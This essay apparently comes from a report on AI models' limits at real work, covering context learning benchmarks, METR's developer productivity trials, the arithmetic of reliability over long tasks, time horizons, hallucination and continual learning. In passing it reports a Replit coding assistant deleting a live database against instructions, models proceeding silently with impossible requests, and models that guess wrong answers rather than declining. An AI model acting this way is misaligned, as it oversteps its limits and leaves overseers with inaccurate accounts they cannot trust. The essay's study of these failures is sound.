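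A model can get most of an answer right and still score nothing, so the low scores can be misleading about how much the models get wrong. If every task had 17 requirements and a model met each one 92% of the time, independently of the rest, it would solve only 24% of the tasks. At 98%, it would solve 71%. Failures probably cluster in the harder tasks, in which case the models' true rate per requirement is below 92%. This scoring may be harsh as a measure of learning, but it is often fair as a measure of usefulness, because a drone without airspace clearance can't legally take off.

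*Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traced about 17,500 required items to their sources and found that 95.5% came from something in the task or its context, usually an explicit statement. Dou and colleagues sorted the failures by type, and some answers failed in several ways. More than half of GPT-5.1's failed answers ignored something in the context, 61.5% misapplied something, and 35% broke an instruction about format. Stronger models ignored the context less often but still misapplied it in at least 60% of their failures.

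Models may misapply documents partly out of a habit that developers have never trained out of them. Models train on public documents, so they can often answer questions about one without being shown it. The AllSpark Team found a model that could answer questions about a well-known technical standard perfectly from memory. When the team changed the names and numbers in the standard and asked the model again without showing it the new version, its score fell to nearly zero.

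The team altered 3,515 documents in this way and used one model to write questions about them. A second model answered each question with and without the document, and the team kept only the questions it answered much better with the document. Training Qwen3.6-35B on about 10,000 of the resulting examples raised its CL-bench score from 13.7% to 22.8%. Further training with rewards raised it to 24.6%, slightly above a model with nearly 70 times as many parameters (adjustable connection strengths). This suggests that developers can fix a good part of the weakness with relatively little training. It doesn't show that they can go much further, because the training only brought a small model up to the level of the large ones.

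### Supplying what nobody wrote down

Dalton School returned the ten chairs because their metal feet scraped on the floor during exams. The driver who collected them heard this from the caretaker and mentioned it at lunch, but nobody recorded it. The long-serving colleague knows to quote for chairs with rubber feet. The colleague also knows that the company's rule about three weeks' notice for deliveries dates from when it had only one van, so the manager will waive it for a good customer. A new employee doesn't know these things and will probably quote for the same chairs as last time. The model probably will too, even if it has read every file and applied the discount correctly.

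Software projects are a good place to study this kind of knowledge because developers work on the same code for years and keep much of what they learn in their heads. In METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran a randomized trial with 16 such developers. On average, they had worked on their projects for five years, and the projects contained more than a million lines of code. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

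Tasks took the developers 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still thought it had cut it by 20%.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible reasons and found evidence for five, one of which was that AI lacked the developers' undocumented knowledge of the code. One developer compared AI to a new contributor to the project. Another said the model lacked the team's understanding of the data their program would handle, so it couldn't tell that one odd line had to stay to support older versions. The developer said this understanding was "very hard to give as [context to the model]".

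The evidence for this reason comes from interviews, and the trial can't show how much of the 19% it explains. The developers also slowed down more on tasks they were expert in. That fits the idea that they had knowledge the model lacked, but experts also have less to gain from any help. Unreliable output was another likely cause, since developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Some rejected code may have broken unwritten conventions, and some may just have been wrong.

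In August 2025 METR began a larger trial with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the original group. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning developers now took an estimated 18% less time on tasks with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The estimate for the new recruits was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more, so both intervals include zero.

METR considers these results unreliable and thinks the true gain was probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One admitted to avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026)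 reanalysed the data and estimated a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks where the developers had expected AI to save a lot of time. If AI would have saved even more time on the tasks they held back, leaving those tasks out would have lowered the estimate.

People's own estimates are far higher. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR's staff reported smaller gains in the value of their work than any other group, perhaps because they remembered how wrong the developers' estimates had been in the first trial.

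Even a speedup wouldn't show that the models had acquired the missing knowledge. Both trials measured a developer and a model working together, and the developer could spot and restore a line that the model shouldn't have deleted. If models write the rest of the code faster and better, the pair can save time even though the model still lacks the project's history. The trials are better evidence of how much this gap matters when an expert is there to correct the model's mistakes than of what would happen if the model worked alone.

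### Whether better records would be enough

One view is that models already reason well enough and mainly need more to read, so longer inputs, files of notes and better access to company records will close the gap. Dou and colleagues lean towards this view. They present context as an alternative to retraining, because a model given a full account of a specialist field can start work in it at once. Longer context windows make this more practical each year. A company could record its meetings and give the model the transcripts and emails.

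Notes seem to help. In *From Context to Skills*, a system that turned each context into a set of written skills raised a weaker model's CL-bench score to 16.5%, above the 15.8% that Gemini 3 Pro scored without them. *Context Language Models* (2026) lets a model decide when and how to edit its own context window. In a 12-hour programming test, systems that managed their context kept improving to the end, while a plain one stopped within two hours. The larger of two models also edited its context more often, and the benefit grew with the model's ability.

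But the results on CL-bench count against the idea that models mainly need more to read. Those models had all the information and still failed about three-quarters of the tasks. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* tested 12 existing methods for handling context and found little improvement over supplying the full text. Real records are also messier than a manual. CL-bench Life, which Epoch AI describes as a companion test, uses everyday chats, scattered notes and activity logs, and the best score in the table is 21.5%. Working from ten years of office messages is a task of this kind.

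The opposing view is that the records don't contain much of what a worker needs. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell." An experienced salesperson may sense from the headteacher's tone that a price is too high but be unable to explain how. If Polanyi was right, even the most carefully kept company archive will never hold this knowledge.

But Polanyi's point explains only some of what is missing from the files. The caretaker's complaint about the scraping chairs is easy to put into words, and the driver did so at lunch. Nobody recorded it because nobody expected to need it. A company could collect many such facts by interviewing its staff, but the staff take thousands of things for granted and would have to guess which ones a model might lack.

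A new employee gets around this by asking "Is there anything I should know about this customer?" and by remembering the corrections to the first few quotes. Models can ask questions too, if they recognize that something may be missing. But when Wu and colleagues gave models impossible requests, the models often noticed the problem and went ahead without raising it, which is a bad sign.

How much better records would help depends on how much of the missing knowledge is in the files, how much people could state if asked, and how much they can't put into words. Researchers could measure this by collecting tasks that a model got wrong at a real company and asking experienced staff what knowledge it lacked. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* traced requirements in a similar way, but on a benchmark whose designers had deliberately put everything into the input. At a furniture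 company, the share of requirements that can be traced to the input could be far below 95.5%.

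## Precision and reliability over long tasks

A model that has every fact it needs can still spoil a long task with one slip. Suppose the quote for Dalton School takes 100 small steps, such as copying a price or multiplying it by a quantity, and a mistake in any of them makes the quote wrong. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, and nobody repairs its mistakes, its chance of getting all n steps right is:

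chance of success = pⁿ

| Success on each step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | Almost none |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

On a job where 100 steps depend on one another, a worker with a 99% chance of getting each step right will produce something wrong nearly two times out of three. The same accuracy would earn a student an excellent mark on an exam, because each mistake affects only one question.

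Reliability is how consistently a model succeeds when it repeats the same or a similar task. Researchers had little reason to study it while models couldn't do long tasks at all, so this is another case of masking. Unreliability became a practical problem once models succeeded often enough for people to depend on them.

The same formula gives the longest task that a model can finish with a chosen chance of success, s:

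number of steps = ln s / ln p

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task without error. At 99.9% accuracy, it has the same chance of completing 693 steps. This improvement of less than one percentage point would hardly show on a benchmark of short questions, but it lets the model complete tasks ten times as long. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha et al., 2025) makes this argument against the view that AI progress was slowing down.

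"The Illusion of Diminishing Returns" tested how well models carry out a long task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. Each model received a dictionary that matched words with numbers. In every turn, the model received some of the words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total. Larger models kept the total right for many more turns than smaller ones, even when the smaller ones were nearly perfect on a single turn.

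Accuracy on each step fell as the task went on, so the steps weren't independent. This was partly because models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. When Sinha and colleagues planted wrong totals in the record of earlier turns, later answers got worse. Larger models had the same weakness, but models that reasoned before answering largely avoided it. In a version with all the words in one prompt, GPT-5 could handle more than 1,000 steps, and Claude 4 Sonnet, the runner-up, could handle 432. Adding up numbers is far simpler than most work, which makes the failures more informative because the models can't have failed for lack of a plan.

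### Checking and repair

People rarely get 100 steps right in a row either. They reread their work, notice that a total looks odd and fix it. If checking catches and repairs a share c of the mistakes, the success rate on each step becomes:

p + (1 − p) × c

If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, it has a 37% chance of finishing 100 steps correctly. A checker that fixes 90% of the errors raises the success rate on each step to 99.9% and the chance of finishing correctly to 90%. But if the checker also spoils 1% of the correct steps, the success rate on each step drops to 98.9% and the chance for the whole task to 33%, which is worse than not checking.

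Checking doesn't have to happen at every step. Suppose a model splits the 100 steps into ten stages of ten steps, a perfect test follows each stage, and the model may redo a failed stage once. It completes a stage on the first attempt 90% of the time and within two attempts 99% of the time. It finishes all ten stages 91% of the time, while doing only about 10% more work.

A model can contribute to the 17-million-line Riemann proof because Lean rejects invalid steps, so the model or a mathematician can find the mistake and try again. If each line had a one-in-a-million chance of containing an error that nobody repaired, the chance of a valid proof would have been about one in 24 million. Most office work has no equivalent of Lean. A model that checks its own price quote may misread the discount policy the second time for the same reason as the first.

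Splitting up work could also make very long projects easier than their length suggests. Cotra argues that hardly any task inherently takes a year, since a big software project is mostly a collection of smaller ones that different people can do. If agents could consistently finish 80-hour tasks, some of them could manage larger projects by dividing them among the rest. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. The arithmetic also implies that somebody has to test each piece before other pieces depend on it.

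### The constant-hazard model

Real tasks don't come in equal steps, so it is hard to say how many steps a task has. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, used human working time instead. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, borrowed the idea of a hazard rate from the statistics of survival. Here it means the chance that an agent fails in the next minute of a task, given that it hasn't failed yet, where the minutes are those a person would need. If the hazard rate is the same throughout, then:

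chance of success = (1/2)^(t/h)

Ord compares an agent's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, to the half-life of a radioactive atom. An agent with a one-hour horizon completes 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 12.5% of three-hour tasks. This explains why an agent that can do a day's work half the time can't do two days' work as reliably, since its chance of getting through both days is only 25%.

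The model also predicts the horizon at any other success rate, q:

horizon at q = h × ln q / ln 0.5

The 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh of it, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. In 2025 Ord found that the model fitted METR's data roughly as well as METR's own curve did, with one parameter instead of two. Later measurements have been less kind to it:

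| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | 80% horizon at constant hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.25 | 19 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 0.18 | 44 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 hours 30 minutes | 1 hour 3 minutes | 0.07 | 4 hours 40 minutes |

The GPT-5 figures are METR's, as quoted in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) when the model came out. METR measured GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on its original task suite, and Claude Opus 4.6 on the larger suite of January 2026. The last row shows METR's first estimate for Opus 4.6, from February. In March METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves, which lowered the 50% horizon to just under 12 hours, according to its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). The 80% horizon stayed a little above one hour, so the ratio was still about 0.1.

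Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate in February 2026. He was persuaded by Gus Hamilton, who had fitted METR's data with a more flexible curve:

chance of success = (1/2)^((t/h)^k)

When k is 1, this is Ord's original model. When k is below 1, the hazard rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and hadn't changed much as models improved. For METR's human testers it was about 0.37. The table gives the success rates that these values imply for an agent or person with the same 50% horizon:

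| Length of task | Constant hazard (k = 1) | AI agents (k = 0.6) | People (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sixteenth of the horizon | 96% | 88% | 78% |
| Equal to the horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Twice the horizon | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| 16 times the horizon | 0.002% | 3% | 14% |

People's success falls more slowly as tasks get longer, possibly because people are better at recovering from mistakes. The slower fall may also come from differences in ability among METR's testers, as Ord suggested in 2025. On long tasks the weaker testers drop out and the remaining successes come from the stronger ones, so the overall success rate falls slowly even if each tester has a constant hazard rate. Mixing easy and hard tasks has the same effect on an agent's curve.

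GPT-5's results show that tasks do differ in this way. METR found that GPT-5 succeeded in all six runs on a third of the tasks of about two hours. If it had a 50% chance of success in every run, it would do so on fewer than 2% of them. Much of the apparent randomness in its average success rate comes from GPT-5 being able to do some tasks and not others.

### Horizons at 99%

An employer may not be satisfied with 80%, let alone 50%. At higher success rates, METR's February curve for Claude Opus 4.6 gives startlingly short horizons:

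| Success rate | Constant hazard | METR's curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 14 hours 30 minutes | 14 hours 30 minutes |
| 80% | 4 hours 40 minutes | 1 hour 3 minutes |
| 90% | 2 hours 12 minutes | 14 minutes |
| 99% | 13 minutes | 9 seconds |

A model that succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person nearly two days of work would apparently succeed 99% of the time only on tasks that take a person nine seconds. This extrapolation is weak, though, and METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. Measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result. To be 95% confident that a model fails less than 1% of the time, we would need to see it succeed about 300 times in a row, which is more than the number of tasks in METR's whole January suite.

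The curve is also very sensitive to failures on easy tasks. It predicts that a strong model will almost never fail a very short task, but models occasionally do, so the fitted curve flattens to fit these failures. When METR changed the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the change only improved its results. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours. The ratio between the two horizons would then be close to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. The poor result for Ord's first model in the latest row therefore depends heavily on a few failures on easy tasks.

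METR tried several other reasonable curves for the same model, and the 80% horizons differed by a factor of two. A logistic curve with the same steepness for all models predicted unseen results best. This suggests that the differences in steepness between models are largely noise, and the falling ratios in the earlier table may be too. Errors in the human times add more uncertainty. METR estimates that 80% of its testers' individual times are within a factor of three of a task's true length.

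The 90% horizon of 14 minutes is in the middle of the range where Fithian found that longer tasks are barely harder for AI, so a slight change in ability could move it most of the way from two minutes to 30.

According to Ord, Hamilton's curve fits METR's results about as well as the logistic curve does, but gives a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long. Ord calls these horizons "deeply uncertain". Some success rates may also be out of a model's reach, however short the task. METR mentions research suggesting that people fail between one in 200 and one in 100 trivial tasks. A worker who fails one in 200 of even the shortest tasks has a 99% horizon but no 99.9% horizon.

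This uncertainty affects forecasts of when AI will complete long tasks reliably. METR expects horizons at high success rates to follow a similar trend to the 50% horizon. If the 50% and 99% horizons both double every 3.6 months, the 99% horizon should reach any given length about 22 months after the 50% horizon does, assuming constant hazard. Under METR's curve for Claude Opus 4.6, the lag would be nearly four years. It could be longer still, since Naam found that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's own research tasks was growing more slowly than METR's trend.

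### Success in every attempt

Researchers can study reliability without extrapolating by giving a model the same task several times. They can then count the tasks on which it succeeds at least once in k attempts, a score called pass@k, or those on which it succeeds in all k attempts, called pass^k. Two agents with the same average can have very different scores:

| | Average | At least once in 5 | All 5 times |
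|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A always succeeds at half the tasks and never at the rest | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Agent B has a 50% chance on every task | 50% | 97% | 3% |

Agent B is more useful than Agent A for proving theorems, because a proof checker can pick out the one good attempt. For issuing refunds, Agent A is more useful, as long as its owner knows which half of the tasks to give it.

The usual way to estimate pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds k times in a row, is to calculate what fraction of the possible sets of k runs contain only successes. If an agent succeeds in six of eight runs, 15 of the 70 possible sets of four contain only successes, so the estimated chance of four successes in a row is 21%. Raising the 75% success rate to the fourth power instead gives 32%, but this method's estimates are too high on average.

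Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k in 2024 with τ-bench, in which an agent has to help a simulated customer, follow a company's rules and change records in a database. GPT-4o solved about 61% of the retail tasks on average, but it solved fewer than 25% of them in all eight attempts. That is far above the 2% expected if every attempt at every task had an independent 61% chance of success, so GPT-4o was somewhere between Agent A and Agent B.

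Long tasks show the same gap. Cotra reports that METR's suite had 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, but only four reliably. In June, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved before, but it occasionally misread subtle instructions. METR judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

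### Whether reliability has kept up with ability

In the most detailed study of this question, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web browsing and work with files, and 26 of the 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, because another team had found errors in the other 24.

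Each model attempted every task five times. The team also reworded the instructions, made some of the agents' tools fail and changed the format of the data. After each task they asked the model how confident it was. From the results they calculated three scores and averaged them:

- consistency, or whether repeated runs have the same outcome, follow a similar path and cost about the same
- robustness, or how well the model copes with new wording, faulty tools and changed formats
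- predictability, or how well the model's stated confidence matches its results

Over 24 months of releases, average success rose much faster than this combined reliability score. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA.

Part of the gap comes from how Rabanser and colleagues defined reliability. They wanted a measure that didn't depend on ability, so they scored the consistency of outcomes on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs. An agent that fails all five runs gets the same maximum score of 1 as one that always succeeds. If a better model succeeds in three of the five, consistency drops to 0.04, although any user would prefer the better model. Most models also handled faulty tools and changed formats well from the start, so those scores had little room to rise. The study therefore doesn't show that the chance of succeeding on every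 attempt has stayed the same.

Some of the separate findings are harder to explain away. Agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again, even though the team had turned off randomness in the models' word choice wherever the settings allowed it. Many models handled real technical faults well but were sensitive to harmless changes of wording, such as "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways and so vary more from run to run.

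This matters more when nobody reviews the output before it takes effect. The team points out that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable working on its own. Programmers can use unreliable coding tools because they review the code before running it. A customer-service agent that issues refunds has no reviewer, and wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation in the τ-bench runs.

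The severity of a failure matters as well as its frequency. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review of the field, notes that most agent failures are harmless but a few are catastrophic, so an average can hide the ones that matter. Rabanser and colleagues kept safety out of their combined score for the same reason. They mention a coding assistant from Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, though they found fewer violations in recent models. For comparison, they cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

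### Hallucination and guessing

Many steps in a long task depend on a fact, and a model may state a false one as confidently as a true one. Researchers call this hallucination. AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, asks 6,000 questions on subjects such as law, health and software, and lets models decline to answer. Its hallucination rate is:

wrong answers / all questions that the model did not answer correctly

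The leading models of autumn 2026 had very different rates. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra in November. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports October rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

These figures measure how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining when it doesn't know the right one, not the share of all its responses that are false. A model that answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, gets 60 wrong and declines 40 has a hallucination rate of 60% (60 of the 100 questions it didn't answer correctly), but only 6% of its responses are false. A model that answers 300 correctly, gets 70 wrong and declines 630 has a rate of just 10%, but 7% of its responses are false, and it is much less helpful. The rate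 therefore needs to be read together with the number of correct answers.

Adam Kalai and colleagues, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), trace part of the problem to how developers score models. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 10% sure of its answers therefore averages 0.1 points per question by guessing and zero by saying "I don't know", so it should always guess. Developers who train and select models for high scores will end up with models that guess.

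OpenAI, where Kalai works, gave an example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. Its model o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. A leaderboard that counts only correct answers would rank o4-mini slightly ahead, though it gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model a confidence threshold, t, and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 75%, the model loses three points for a mistake, so guessing raises its expected score only if it is more than 75% sure. They want developers to put such penalties into the main benchmarks, because a separate hallucination test can't outweigh dozens of others that reward guessing.

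Scoring can't be the whole explanation, because Kalai and colleagues themselves show that a model picks up some false beliefs before anyone scores its answers. Facts such as an obscure person's birthday follow no pattern, so a model that has seen one only once in its training text has little to learn it from. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear just once, the researchers expect the model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong before any scoring.

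The penalty also works only if a model can identify which of its answers are doubtful. Rabanser and colleagues measured two versions of this ability. Calibration means that a model is right 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence. Discrimination means that its confidence is higher when it is right than when it is wrong. A model that succeeds on 70% of tasks and reports 70% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but nobody could use its reports to decide which results to check. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where it got worse in some of the newest models.

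### Comparison with human error

People also make mistakes, guess and forget what they were told, so making some errors doesn't put AI below human level. On METR's original suite, people succeeded at about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, and at a little over 20% of those that took 12 hours. Recent models have 50% horizons far longer than an hour and a half. The comparison favors the models because METR's testers were free to give up, but these figures still give little support to the claim that people are more reliable at self-contained software tasks.

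Employees and AI models differ more in the kinds of errors they make than in how often they make them. Employees tend to make different mistakes from one another, so a colleague who reads the chair quote has a good chance of spotting what its author missed. Copies of one model share its weaknesses, so if the model misreads the new discount policy, it may get every quote wrong that week, whereas a sales team would probably get some right. But a shared mistake is easier to notice, and a developer can correct it in all the copies at once, while a manager has to correct employees one by one.

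People are only moderately good at finding errors. In a 1999 experiment, Raymond Panko, who studies spreadsheets, asked students to find mistakes he had planted in one. Students working alone found 63% of them, and groups of three found 83%. If checkers this good fixed every error they found in the 100-step quote without adding new ones, its chance of being right would rise from 37% to 69% with one checker, or to 84% with a group of three. People can also misjudge their own work. The developers in METR's first trial believed that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

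Still, people are better at acting on their doubts. An employee who isn't sure about the discount can leave the line blank and ask the manager. Models often carry on, as they did with Wu and colleagues' impossible requests, and the weak discrimination scores on GAIA suggest that they often don't doubt answers that are wrong.

Individual care is not enough to limit catastrophes to one per billion flight hours, so airlines rely on second pilots, duplicated instruments and checklists to catch the mistakes that any one person will make. Developers can build similar checks around models, but a second copy of the same model is a poor substitute for a second pilot because it is likely to miss the same mistakes as the first.

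## Learning from experience

When a sales manager corrects a mistake in a price quote for chairs, the employee who made the mistake will usually remember the correction. A model will follow the correction for the rest of the conversation, but it may make the same mistake in the next one. In AI research, continual learning means gaining lasting knowledge or skills from experience after training, without losing existing ones.

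Training stores knowledge in a model's weights, the adjustable strengths of the network's connections. During a task, the model also uses whatever is in its context window. Its contents disappear when the conversation ends, but the software around the model can save notes and load them into a later conversation.

Only training changes a model's weights, and developers freeze them before release. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) points out that deployed models therefore learn nothing from their conversations with users. When an assistant seems to remember someone, it is reading saved notes. *Teaching AI to learn*, from the AI news site Transformer, compares such a model to the man in the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories, so he tattoos clues on his body.

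Companies freeze a model's weights partly as a precaution. If feedback changed the weights immediately, malicious users could teach the model to be abusive. The computer scientist Yejin Choi warned in January 2026 that earlier safety tests might no longer be valid for a model that kept learning. A company might therefore hold back continual learning even if it had a method that worked.

### Why new training damages old skills

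In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small neural network to add one to single-digit numbers, then to add two. After a single round of training on adding two, it could no longer add one correctly. Researchers call this sudden loss of old skills catastrophic forgetting.

Learning a new example can make a network wrong about an old one, even if the network has only two weights. Suppose it predicts a customer's discount by adding one weight if the order is large and another if the customer is a school. Both weights are 5, so a large order from a school correctly gets 10%. A new example then shows that a large order from a hotel should get 8%. The network predicts 5%, so training raises the large-order weight from 5 to 8. This corrects the hotel's discount but also raises the school's to 13%, which is wrong.

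For a network this simple, the damage from one update is:

change in old answer = step size × error on new example × overlap

The step size sets how far an update moves the weights, and the overlap is the number of features that the two examples share. The step size is 1, the error is 3 and the overlap is 1, so the school's discount moves by 3 points. If the examples shared no features, the discount wouldn't move. In a language model, the same weights help produce answers on very different subjects, so some overlap is hard to avoid.

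Weights of 8 and 2 would have given both customers the right discount, so the network had room for both facts. Training didn't reach those weights because the hotel isn't a school, so training on its example left the school weight unchanged. There was also no old example to reveal the new error. Forgetting can therefore happen in a network with plenty of spare capacity.

Making models bigger may not reduce forgetting. *CLaaS* (2026), which proposes a way for models to learn from feedback while in use, cites a finding by Luo and colleagues that forgetting got worse as language models got larger. Those models had between one and seven billion weights, far fewer than the leading models have. The larger models also started with higher scores, so their scores had further to fall.

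### Four remedies

| Remedy | What it stores | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and retrieval | Text or facts outside the model | The model has to find the right note and apply it correctly |
| Periodic retraining | New knowledge throughout the weights | It is slow and expensive, and it needs old data |
| Small added sets of weights | A correction to a frozen model | They can't hold a large change of skill |
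| Memory that updates during use | Recent experience in part of the network | Researchers have mostly tested it in small models |

Notes don't change the model's weights, so they can't make it forget what the weights already store. *DYNA* (2026), for example, puts new facts in an external graph that the model can consult. But a model may use a note where it isn't relevant. *When Memories Get Good* predicts that notes will become a useful substitute for continual learning, but it also reports that the model Kimi K2.5 kept bringing up an irrelevant note that Claude ignored. Notes work better for facts, such as the school's complaint about scraping chairs, than for skills, such as judging when a customer is about to walk away.

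Retraining a model on old and new material together works, but in *Language Models Need Sleep*, Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026) consider it too expensive for frequent updates. Developers can instead continue training the existing model on new material with some old examples mixed in, which is called replay. In the discount network, replaying the school example would push the weights towards 8 and 2. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) found that even a small share of old data greatly reduced forgetting. Replay is still too slow for a discount policy issued this morning, and a company that uses someone else's model may not have the old data.

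Another method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them:

new weights = W + B × A

W is a large grid of frozen weights, while B and A are thin grids whose product has the same shape as W. If W has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it contains 16 million weights. With a thickness of eight, B and A together contain only 64,000, or 0.4% as many. A developer can remove the addition and get the original model back exactly, but while it is attached it can change old answers. *CLaaS* cites evidence that LoRA reduces forgetting. Transformer compares LoRA to putting sticky notes in a cookbook, which works for changing recipes but would be a poor way to turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual.

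Google researchers have tried to build memory into the network. Their Titans design, from December 2024, has a small module that changes its own weights when something surprising happens, while the main model stays frozen. Nested Learning, from November 2025, uses layers that change at different speeds, with faster ones to absorb new information and slower ones to preserve old knowledge.

*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that recent techniques for learning in the weights could make the path to AGI shorter than people expect, if they scale and no other major obstacle appears. Scaling is a big assumption because Hope, the model built on Nested Learning, had at most 1.3 billion weights, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro has an estimated trillion, according to Transformer. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the site that the method probably just makes a model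 "forget a little bit less". He added that people still have to prepare the model's training data, whereas a person at work has to notice what is worth learning.

### Experiments in 2025 and 2026

Some of the best results come from models that write their own study material. In 2025, MIT researchers introduced SEAL, in which a model reads a passage, writes notes on it, trains on those notes, and gets a reward if it then answers questions better. Behrouz and colleagues built on this with a method called Sleep. Their model first moves recent knowledge from its fast-changing layers into newly activated weights in slower-changing ones. It then "dreams" by generating practice material about what it has just learned.

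They tested models on facts from short passages without letting them see the passages again:

| Method | After one passage | After 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| No training on the passages | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Ordinary training on the passages | 33.4% | 32.0% |
| SEAL | 46.7% | 43.2% |
| Sleep | 48.9% | 46.2% |

Ordinary training barely helped, perhaps because a model that can predict the wording of a passage still can't answer a question worded differently. Most of the improvement came from practice material, since Sleep scored only 35.7% after one passage without dreaming. But even the best method got more than half of the questions wrong, and most people could answer them easily with the passage in front of them.

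Behrouz and colleagues also had models learn to translate Manchu and Kalamang, two languages missing from their original training. A standard model that relied on its context window could learn either language alone, but lost most of the gain when it learned them one after the other. The version of Hope with the most sleep stages did almost as well learning them in sequence as it did learning each separately. This is encouraging, but two languages are a much shorter sequence of tasks than a person learns in a year at work.

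Preventing forgetting can make it harder to correct outdated knowledge. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight methods on Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba. The model first had to learn three unrelated tasks in a row: using software tools, answering finance questions and answering biology questions. Only self-distillation, which trains a model on new material while pulling it towards its own earlier answers, finished with all three scores at or above their starting levels.

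The researchers then trained the model on facts that had changed in Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026, and checked whether it could still answer questions about facts that hadn't changed. They scored the answers from 0 to 1. With self-distillation, the score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 over three rounds. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, raised the score on changed facts by only 0.016 on average, but didn't lower the score on unchanged ones. When the task was to predict share prices from company reports, where the feedback is very noisy, reinforcement learning made the model worse, while self-distillation raised its accuracy on later years to about 62%.

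A method can cause forgetting even if it doesn't change a model's weights. GEPA, which repeatedly rewrites a model's instructions, improved the finance score by almost 40%, but nearly all of that gain disappeared after GEPA was applied to biology. It also had the highest score on changed Wikipedia facts, 0.24, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. The cause is similar to the one in the discount network. GEPA kept whichever instructions worked on the new material without testing them on the old.

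These results are a small example of the hills argument. A researcher concerned only with forgetting would have chosen self-distillation after the three-task test, then learned from the Wikipedia test that updating facts was a separate problem. However, these tests used only one small model without extended reasoning, and larger models might behave differently.

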